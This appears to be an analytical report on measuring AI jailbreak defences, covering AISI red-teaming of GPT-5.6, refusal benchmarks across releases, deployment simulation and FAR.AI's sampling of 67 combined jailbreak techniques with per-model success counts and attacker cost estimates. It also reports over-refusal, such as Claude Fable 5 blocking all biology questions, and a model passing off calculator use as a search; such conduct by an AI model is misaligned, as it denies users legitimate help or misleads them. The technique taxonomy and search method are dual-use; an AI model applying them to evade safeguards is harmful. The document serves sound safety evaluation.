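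Suppose a model has 200 universal jailbreaks that experts could find, and finding the first takes six hours. Over four rounds, testers find 20 of them and the developer patches each one. The model would now pass every regression test, but 180 jailbreaks would remain. If the experts search at random, finding the next one would take about 6.7 hours, only slightly longer than the first.

If each patch also stopped four similar jailbreaks, only 100 would remain and the next would take about 12 hours to find. The regression suite would pass in both cases, but the time to the next jailbreak would be very different. Real jailbreaks can't be counted so neatly, and experts don't search at random, but the example shows that the time to the next jailbreak can indicate how far patches generalise even when the suite's results are identical.

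The contrast between 700,000 GPU hours and a few hours of expert work is also less surprising given that GPU hours measure how much computation a developer used for searching, not how many attack routes it tried. An automated attacker can use a lot of computation on variations of a few ideas, as happened when prompts from the attacker that He and colleagues trained clustered around two templates. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of its search by route, so its testing coverage is unknown.

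### Attackers without AISI's access

AISI had much more information than a real attacker would. It could read the reasoning of the language model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of that monitor's policy, and the classifiers' labels in real time. The private teams could also see the monitor's reasoning and the labels. An ordinary attacker sees only that the system blocked something, and has to guess which layer blocked it and why.

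The experts' extra access is a good reason not to assume that criminals could jailbreak GPT-5.6 within hours. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) also expect a novice to need far longer than one of their experts, even with the same access. Nobody has published a figure for how much the extra access helps. OpenAI or AISI could measure this by having some experts attack the same version with only an ordinary account.

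The extra access is a weaker defence of the patches themselves. If AISI had about the same access in each round, that access can't explain why AISI could still find a universal jailbreak after the previous ones were patched. And even if an attacker needs special access to discover a jailbreak, someone who bought or copied a finished one would probably not need to see the monitor's reasoning.

### Raising the cost of an attack

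OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them, rather than to eliminate them. By this standard, a safeguard can be useful even if AISI always gets past it.

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on many tasks. If it takes ten hours to find and works on 100 tasks, the attacker has spent six minutes per task. AISI's jailbreaks for long tasks also saved the attacker from having to find a new trick for every turn.

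How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters as much as how long it takes to find. If OpenAI detects and patches each jailbreak within a day, an attacker needs another ten hours of searching for each day of use, but ten hours is little work for a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for two months. OpenAI has a rapid response team for newly reported jailbreaks, and figures on how quickly the team patches them would complement AISI's figures on how quickly experts find them.

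### Bans after a successful jailbreak

OpenAI can still act against an attacker's account after a successful jailbreak. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users' requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user rather than the whole business. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also described arrangements with businesses that have a lot of cybersecurity traffic. Some keep content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a severe risk so that OpenAI can investigate, and others share information about threats.

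These measures probably help most while an attacker is still searching, because failed attempts are likely to set off the monitors. AISI's tests, as OpenAI describes them, don't show how many accounts an attacker would lose before finding a working jailbreak. For example, if the search took 500 attempts and OpenAI banned each account after 20 suspicious attempts, the attacker would need about 25 accounts.

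Bans are less dependable once an attacker has a jailbreak that gets past the monitors, because those monitors produce the warnings that lead to bans. A pattern across many conversations might still reveal the attacker. To test this, AISI would have to use its jailbreak for days from ordinary accounts with enforcement on, and record how much it could do before OpenAI stopped it.

### Measuring the time to the next jailbreak

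AISI has already compared models by how long it takes to find a jailbreak. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first system, and the attack worked on 98% of requests. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which worked on 89%.

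In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) called this "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was developing better ones. He still considered the improvement real, and attributed such gains to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to models becoming generally more capable.

The times needed to find jailbreaks are comparable only when the conditions are similar. For the same kind of request, it took 30 minutes to jailbreak one recent model and five hours to jailbreak another company's model. For a single model, AISI needed five hours to find a jailbreak for biological requests but only ten minutes for another harmful category. The six hours for GPT-5.5 were for cyber requests, so they don't show that its safeguards were weaker than those of the model that took seven hours to jailbreak for biological requests.

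How long one search takes also depends a lot on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour and the safeguards haven't changed, a second search will take at least *r* times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + *r*), so it will take at least twice as long a third of the time. A rise from six hours to twelve, based on one jailbreak each time, would therefore be very weak evidence of progress.

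A 42-fold rise, from ten minutes to seven hours, would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so AISI's comparison is fairly convincing despite the small number of searches. The formula doesn't fit the comparison perfectly, because the expert began with a known attack in the first case. Testers would need to find roughly 30 jailbreaks in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

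Good evidence that jailbreaks are getting harder to find with each round would therefore include the hours spent on each new one, with the testers' access, the forbidden requests and the definition of "universal" held constant. It should also include failed searches. If a team finds one jailbreak in five hours and then spends 100 more without finding another, reporting only the first five would make the system look much weaker than it is.

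Testers also get better with practice. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. This can hide an improvement in the safeguards, because a more skilled team may need the same six hours to break a stronger system. One solution is to have the same testers attack the old and new versions during the same week, with half starting on each. If the old version takes three hours on average and the new one takes twelve, the testers' experience can't easily explain the difference.

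It would also help to know how each new jailbreak relates to the patched ones. If most are slight variations, the patches are too narrow. If testers need a new method each time, the patches probably cover the variations, and easy methods may eventually become scarce. AISI expected more testing to find "similar jailbreaks" of GPT-5.6, which suggests that the patches are narrow, though OpenAI doesn't explain how similar AISI thought they would be.

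The published account of GPT-5.6 says that AISI often needed only hours, but it doesn't give times for each round. Readers therefore can't tell whether later rounds took more or less time than earlier ones.

### Later tests

On August 6, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna in ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety document for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the new versions have the same safeguards as the July ones and that the models on their own resist jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors. Its table of contents lists no new outside red-teaming.

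The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were available at once. A patch that passed its retest on the July version could still need checking on the August one. The configuration problem that affected the GPT-5.5 retest could easily recur.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives the clearest comparison so far between old and new jailbreaks. OpenAI ran three kinds of test on the model together with its safeguards:

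- It replayed old jailbreaks and found no material regressions. The cyber ones didn't produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- It tried systematic variations of established attacks, and these produced no successful exploits on the benchmark either.
- It searched for new techniques and found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help with developing exploits. OpenAI then patched these.

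This fits the patching experiments, in which patches usually worked against variations of a known attack but less well against different techniques. However, the tests measured success differently: the old attacks and their variations failed to produce a working exploit, while the new ones succeeded in getting assistance, which is easier. Some of the old jailbreaks might also have got a little help without producing an exploit, so the real difference could be smaller than it looks.

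Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Private teams did have findings on GPT-5.6, but under different conditions. A finding on Astra had to unlock forbidden behaviour while preserving the model's ability, which OpenAI checked with ExploitBench. Astra's testers could see which stages of the safeguard stack had blocked them, whereas the GPT-5.6 testers could also read the monitor's reasoning. The lack of findings on Astra could be due to a stronger system, a stricter definition or less helpful access.

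The amounts of computing aren't comparable either. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 GPU hours, but this counts only the computing for the model under attack. A newer attacking model may also find more jailbreaks per GPU hour.

There is better evidence that the model itself has become more resistant to jailbreaks. Astra refused most of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half of which came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that were quite different from those used in training. The fixed tests probably exaggerate the improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Both kinds of test leave out the rest of the safeguard stack.

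OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September with the same safeguards around them as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the fixed cyber jailbreaks and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguard testing doesn't include a round by AISI. The most direct test of whether Astra is harder to break would be for AISI to attack it with the same access AISI had for GPT-5.6 and record the hours spent on each jailbreak.

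## Refusal changes caused by other updates

Refusals can also change when nobody has reported a jailbreak. When a developer releases a new model, retrains a classifier that was annoying users or changes a setting, the system may start answering some requests it used to refuse, or refusing some it used to answer.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responded to 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's drop is much too large to be due to chance, but a gap like GPT-3.5's would occur by chance about one time in ten. The paper also tested a well-known role-play jailbreak, whose success rate fell from 78% to 31% on GPT-4 but only from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5.

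### Biology refusals across five releases

OpenAI now publishes such comparisons itself. Its biology test uses prompts that were kept out of training and come from red-teaming, real traffic and synthetic data. Severe and dual-use requests are scored by the share of answers that were not unsafe, and harmless requests by the share that the model did not wrongly refuse.

| Model | Severe | Dual use | Harmless |
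|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.954 | 0.945 | not given |

GPT-5.4 was 6.1 percentage points safer than GPT-5.2 on severe requests, but it wrongly refused twice as many harmless ones. GPT-5.5 reversed all of that increase in wrongful refusals and kept nearly all of the safety gain on severe requests, though it lost about three points on dual-use ones. The trade-off between over-refusal and unsafe answers therefore isn't fixed, and better training can reduce one with little increase in the other.

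The July version of Sol went further in the same direction. Its safety scores fell by 1.5 points on both severe and dual-use requests, which OpenAI calls a slight safety regression. Its score on harmless requests rose by 7.2 points, which OpenAI describes as a meaningful reduction in over-refusal.

These percentages apply to very different numbers of requests. If the model received 100,000 harmless biology questions and 100 severe requests a day, and the scores held for both, the July update would produce 7,200 more useful answers and 1.5 more unsafe ones each day. The extra useful answers would justify the added risk if the unsafe ones contained little that an attacker couldn't find elsewhere, but clearly not if a single unsafe answer could help someone start an epidemic.

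### Whether the drop is more than noise

The table omits sample sizes, so the 1.5-point drops are hard to interpret. OpenAI would have needed about 1,600 prompts per model for the drop on severe requests to be significant at the usual 5% level, and about 2,550 for the drop on dual-use requests. The rise on harmless requests is large enough to be significant with fewer than 100 prompts per model.

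The decimals in the scores give a rough idea of how many prompts each set contained. If each score is the number of good answers divided by the number of prompts, only certain totals can produce the published figures. In OpenAI's July table, a set of 280 severe prompts fits every model's score except GPT-5.5's. A set of 202 fits all the dual-use scores, and one of 92 fits all the harmless scores, again except GPT-5.5's. These sizes are guesses, since some larger sets would also fit and GPT-5.5 may have had a few missing answers.

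With sets of that size, Sol gave about four more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5 on severe requests and about three more on dual-use ones. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time on severe requests and 60% of the time on dual-use ones. Sol also refused about seven fewer harmless requests, an improvement that would happen by chance only a few times in a hundred.

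Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, but probably still not sensitive enough. Even if Sol had failed on every severe prompt that GPT-5.5 failed on, plus four more, a four-to-nothing split would occur by chance one time in eight.

The two smaller GPT-5.6 models also scored below GPT-5.5 on severe requests, with 0.950 for Terra and 0.946 for Luna. This makes a real decline somewhat more likely, but the three comparisons aren't independent, because the models come from one family and are all compared with the same GPT-5.5 score. If that score was high by chance, all three models would look worse than they are.

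In August, Sol's dual-use score rose by 3.4 points, more than twice the drop that OpenAI had called a regression a month earlier. This time OpenAI described the new version as on par with the old. It ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so it may not have tested the two versions under the same conditions. Without a score for harmless requests, readers can't tell whether the August version got safer by judging requests better or by refusing more of them.

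### The model alone and the whole stack

These scores leave out the classifiers and monitors, which catch some of the model's mistakes. GPT-5.6's monitoring system has 94.8% recall on biology. If it missed cases independently of the model, unsafe answers to about 0.3% of severe requests would get past both layers (0.057 × 0.052). With GPT-5.5's model score and an equally good monitor, the figure would be about 0.2%. But if the monitor tends to miss the same requests as the model, GPT-5.6's figure could be as high as 5.2%. Only a test of both layers on the same prompts would show where in that range the system lies.

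The monitor also affects harmless requests. OpenAI uses it to block some dual-use help that the model would otherwise give, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. The monitor could also block a legitimate question close to that boundary even when the model would answer it, so Sol's score of 0.989 probably overstates how often users get answers to such questions.

Developers sometimes rely on one layer of protection to make up for a weaker score in another. The August version of Sol scored 0.914 on sexual content, down from 0.970 for the ChatGPT model it replaced. OpenAI applies an additional safeguard intended to keep graphic material from users. A tester who compared only the models would report weaker refusals, even if people using ChatGPT noticed no change.

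According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that runs the model under a different system prompt may not get that improvement.

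### Harder tests for better models

OpenAI stopped relying on its older tests of disallowed content because they had become relatively saturated, meaning that models already scored close to the maximum. A test is hardly useful for measuring progress when one version scores 99.8% and the next 99.9%. It can still be used to detect a large drop in performance, so an old test is worth keeping as a regression test.

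The replacements, called Production Benchmarks, are difficult conversations based on real traffic and focused on cases that existing models didn't yet handle well. Scores have more room to change on these benchmarks, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Choosing prompts by past failures can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't changed. If a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, one run will yield about 100 failures. If the same model is run again on just those 100 prompts, it will get about 90 right. OpenAI reduces this problem by rerunning the older models for its comparisons. But the set still consists of the older models' weak spots, so a new model with different weak spots will look better on it than it should.

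Hard test sets can also be small. On extremism, the August version of Sol scored 0.906, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The reported extremism scores would all fit a set of 53 prompts. If the set was that size, the August version gave two more bad answers than its predecessor.

A drop on a hard test may not show up in ordinary use. In simulated conversations with difficult users, the August version's score on self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

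### Replaying past conversations

To predict what will happen in ordinary use, OpenAI has started to simulate a model's deployment before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the technical details. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked like this:

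1. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. It used only text conversations, and only from users who allow the company to improve its models with their data.
2. It removed GPT-5.5's last answer from each conversation and kept everything before it.
3. Sol wrote a new last answer.
4. An automated grader labelled the new answers for each category of disallowed content.
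5. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 regenerate its own answers in the same way, and compared the two models' rates.

The last step matters because a simulation never matches the real product exactly. For example, web searches return different results. If such differences affect both models about equally, they will largely cancel out when OpenAI compares the two simulations.

OpenAI used a two-sided Fisher exact test with a significance level of 0.1 to separate real changes from noise. Suppose each model answers 100,000 conversations, and graders find 50 violations from the old model and 70 from the new one. If both models were equally likely to produce violations, the 120 violations would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. That makes the difference significant at the 0.1 level, but not at the more common 0.05 level.

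Overall, the simulation predicted about as many violations from Sol as from GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed answers about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI didn't correct for testing many categories at once. With ten categories and no real changes, a test at this level could produce up to one false alarm on average, so one of the two changes may well be due to chance.

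### How accurate the forecasts are

OpenAI measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. If 10 in 100,000 real answers break a rule, a forecast of 12 is off by a factor of 1.2, and so is a forecast of about 8.3. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had actually done, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2.

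This is easier than predicting a new model's behaviour, because people may ask a new model different things from those in the recorded conversations. In the earlier study, which forecast the behaviour of several releases from their predecessors' conversations, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The behaviour in that case was using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was forecast to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers but occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

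Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13, about what guessing would achieve. A small drop on selected biology prompts may therefore be a poor forecast of what users will see.

Across all 20 categories it tracked for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It was more useful in the 11 categories where the rate really changed, beating that assumption in 8 of them.

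Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical category, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest jumps came between models. Changes in users' requests or updates to the system prompt could explain some of the variation within a deployment. A developer who tests only at each new release will therefore miss some shifts.

### Why ordinary traffic says little about attackers

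A random sample is good at measuring common behaviour. If a model mishandles one answer in 1,000, a million simulated answers will contain about 1,000 examples. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample that size. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to red-teaming.

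Deliberate attacks are rare, and they probably make up an even smaller share of the sample than of real traffic, because attackers can refuse to share data with OpenAI. The earlier study also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from businesses that connect to the models directly, and attackers can use any of these.

A larger sample also wouldn't show how attackers adapt to Sol. In a real attack, each message responds to the model's previous answer, but the simulation replays messages written to GPT-5.5 and regenerates only one answer. An old jailbreak may fail in the replay even though its author could have quickly fixed it. This is how the simulation could predict no overall increase in violations for a model that AISI was jailbreaking in every round of testing.

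Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimates for the oversampling. That would help with rare accidents and with attacks that people have already tried, but it can't add a technique that doesn't appear in any past conversation.

The method seems better suited to measuring over-refusal, because over-refusal mostly affects ordinary users. A developer could replay past conversations through the old and new versions, safeguards included, and count how many harmless requests each one refuses. Outsiders could do this less accurately with public data. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat instead of OpenAI's own traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the simulation still identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

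### Loosening Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic deliberately reduced refusals in August 2026 by loosening the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The model had launched in June with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

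Rewriting the classifier's constitution took several weeks and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Staff described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Fable 5 should now usually answer questions about symptoms or lab results, while requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5.

There is much less evidence on safety. Anthropic says the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content, but gives no detection rate from before or after the change. It also says it requires classifiers to withstand jailbreaks, but the announcement doesn't describe a retest with jailbreaks or give their success rate.

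The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the update also removed correct ones. If there were 1,000 fallbacks a day, 10 of them for dangerous requests, and the update cut the total to 150, the drop would be 85% whether the 850 that disappeared were all for harmless requests or included all 10 for dangerous ones.

The effect on users and attackers depends largely on how the fallbacks disappeared. If the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, users benefit, possibly without any gain for attackers. If Anthropic mainly moved the cutoff, it gave up part of its safety margin, and a dangerous request may now need less disguise to get through. Anthropic's account suggests some of both, since it describes a classifier that draws finer distinctions and a boundary that lets more requests through.

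Anthropic could check whether a classifier update reduced false positives without weakening protection by sending the same held-out jailbreaks and harmless questions through the old and new versions. If the old classifier stopped 95 of 100 jailbreaks, a new one that stops 94 offers almost the same protection, while one that stops 70 is much weaker. The old pinned jailbreaks belong in this comparison too, because training on many new examples of acceptable biology could make the classifier miss a jailbreak that an earlier version had learned to block.

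The result would have mattered beyond Fable 5. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model, with the same biology safeguards.

### Changes in policy and configuration

An update can also make a pinned test out of date. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is part of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. A regression test that required the system to block that request would fail on Fable 5.1 even though the system was working as intended. The developer should split the test in two rather than delete it, because the same technique also produced exploit code. One test would pass if the system answered about the vulnerability, and the other would pass if it withheld the exploit.

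In another case at Anthropic, a flag meant only for internal use disabled blocking for roughly 50,000 contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disabled logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. No model had changed, and nobody needed a jailbreak. A regression suite run from an ordinary customer account could have passed every day during this period, because the fault was in a configuration the suite didn't test.

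## FAR.AI's sampling of combined jailbreak techniques

The contents of a regression suite depend on which jailbreaks people happen to report. In July 2026, FAR.AI instead defined a very large set of possible attacks, drew a sample and ran it on the leading models of four companies. A random sample can show roughly how much of the whole set works, including the parts that nobody has tried. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the models and none on the other two.

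### From 67 techniques to 1,500 attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and sorted them by the part each plays in an attack:

- 23 core strategies, which frame the forbidden request, for example as role-play or as a document to complete
- 21 augmentations, which support the attack without containing the request, such as a claim of authority
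- 17 transformations, which encode or translate the text or turn it into an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer

An attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. That would allow 23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7 combinations, or about 6 billion. Some techniques are incompatible, and the researchers estimate that more than 10^8 combinations are valid.

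FAR.AI's researchers mostly kept the mechanisms of public jailbreak prompts but wrote new text for them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. The sample therefore tests whether a developer's patches cover new versions and combinations of known techniques. The researchers don't report running the original prompts for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the new wording helped.

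FAR.AI drew two samples of attacks. For the random sample, it spread 1,000 attacks evenly over the 23 core strategies and made the other choices at random. For the expert-guided sample, an experienced red-teamer put together 500 attacks, also spread evenly over the core strategies, and added techniques that usually work in practice.

FAR.AI ran both samples on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It also tested three older models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The 1,500 attacks are at most 0.0015% of the valid combinations, but a random sample's precision depends on its size, not on the share of combinations it covers.

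### Requests and grading

Each attack carried requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. There were 72 requests per domain, or 360 in all. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

When the researchers asked the models to rate these 360 requests, three models rated every one as harmful or blocked the question, and Grok 4.5 did so for all but one. With no jailbreak and ten tries per request, Grok 4.5 helped with 15 of the 180 technical requests and none of the openly malicious ones. With a jailbreak, however, the openly malicious requests were hardly any harder to get answered than the technical ones, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. Recognising a malicious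 purpose evidently gave the models little protection once an attacker had disguised the request.

An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated graders. They checked whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a list written for that request.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

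1. They ran all 1,500 attacks on 8 requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least 4.
2. They ran the survivors on 24 new requests from that domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so that stage loses few good attacks. But an attack that falls below the final threshold doesn't count at all, even if it works on 50 of the 72 requests. A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give some harmful answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on one cyber request without any jailbreak.

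Grading errors probably made the success counts too low. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real successes. The errors were worst in biology, where people judged that 20 of 40 answers the graders had marked as failures contained real help. If that rate held throughout the study, an attack that scored 50% in biology would actually have worked on about 75% of requests. The sample is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about biology results of zero.

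Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. People also checked 100 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5 and found no real successes, though both models are older than those in the main comparison.

### Results on the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
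| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attack appears in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. The 95% confidence intervals for the random attacks are about 5% to 8% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks.

Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to most of the core strategies. An even split of 500 attacks gives each strategy at most 22, so the 385 successes must have come from at least 18 of the 23 strategies. If SpaceXAI had completely patched one, at least 17 others would still have worked. The same calculation gives at least 11 successful strategies for Gemini.

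The study included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure over-refusal. This matters most for Fable 5. When the researchers sent the 360 requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5 blocked all of them before it began to answer. Gleave mentions that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, before Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. Somebody would have to repeat the test to find out whether the new version holds up as well.

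### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

The improvement in biology is probably real. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, an attack that worked on only one of them would be as likely to work on the new one as on the old, and the chance that all ten worked only on the old one would be about 1 in 1,000. But the ten attacks may have been similar. If they were variations on three ideas, the chance would be 1 in 8.

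Timm and colleagues don't report what SpaceXAI changed, but a filter in front of the model may have helped. Grok 4.5 blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model generated anything, compared with 39% of the chemical ones and less than 10% in the other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and almost none in other domains. Like Grok 4.5, it had universal jailbreaks in every domain except biology. Timm and colleagues don't give matching figures for Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI may already have had this filter and improved something else.

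Layers other than this kind of filter can also protect a model. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few of the plain requests about chemicals or explosives at this point but still had no universal jailbreak in either domain, so its other layers must have stopped the attacks.

Gleave gives several reasons why biology is better protected. Developers started with biology, their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to develop. Dangerous biology questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones. In chemistry, international conventions already list the weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industrial chemistry. This may explain why chemistry is harder to protect, but the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that it is possible.

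If SpaceXAI had saved the ten biology jailbreaks as pinned regression tests, Grok 4.5 would have passed all ten, but attackers could still choose from hundreds of universal jailbreaks in other domains. Some of those could be the same ten attacks with a different request, since many of the expert-guided attacks worked in three or more domains.

A developer could detect this with little effort. Each pinned test pairs a technique with a request, and the developer could also run that technique with a request from each of the other domains. Ten tests would become fifty, and a patch that protected only biology would fail many of them if the techniques still worked in the other domains.

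A longer answer limit could have inflated the results for Grok 4.5, the newer model. It could write up to 30,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with 8,192 for Grok 4.3, which left more room for harmful details. But the shorter limit may have cut off less than 0.1% of answers, so the difference in limits can't have had much effect.

### What the expert added

Expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search, with a sample half as large. Its success rate per attack was 12 times as high for Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high for Gemini.

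To find out whether the expert had discovered new weaknesses, Timm and colleagues ranked ten model-domain pairs, five for Grok and five for Gemini, by average attack success rate, once for the random attacks and once for the expert-guided ones. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The two rankings were therefore very similar: swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on through a list of ten would give a correlation of 0.94. The researchers conclude that the expert made attacks stronger where random search had already found a weakness.

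A low-effort random search should show developers with little expert time which domains need attention, so that experts can concentrate on those. Random sampling also lets researchers measure what each technique contributes, much as in a randomised trial, by comparing the success rates of attacks with and without it. Most of the techniques that the expert left out made little difference or reduced success.

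The correlation is weaker evidence that random search finds every kind of weakness. The expert had to build attacks from the same 67 techniques and spread them evenly over the same core strategies, which left little room for new ideas. The comparison also uses averages for whole domains, so the correlation would look the same if random search broke Grok's chemistry safeguards with one technique and the expert broke them with another.

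### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI's simplest cost measure divides the cost of a random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The result is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone.

A more careful estimate assumes an attacker who wants a single jailbreak and needs to be sure that it works. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, runs the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first that passes. The estimated cost is the product of four factors:

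cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The correction raises the estimated cost when the successful attacks share most of their techniques, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten separate ideas.

By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok costs $102 for chemical requests, $136 for radiological and nuclear ones, $164 for explosives and $206 for cyber. Gemini's costs in the same domains range from $307 to $581. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the first method but is the most expensive of these four by the second. The order of the models is more reliable than the order of the domains, because Grok always remained the cheapest to break when the researchers varied the second method's settings widely, even though its typical cost moved between about $120 and $925.

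Cost per success is undefined when a search finds nothing, so Timm and colleagues use the largest expected number of successes consistent with that result at 95% confidence, which is about three. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 per success.

They describe the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, but the formula estimates an average, so some attackers will get lucky and spend less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak for $1,500 or less.

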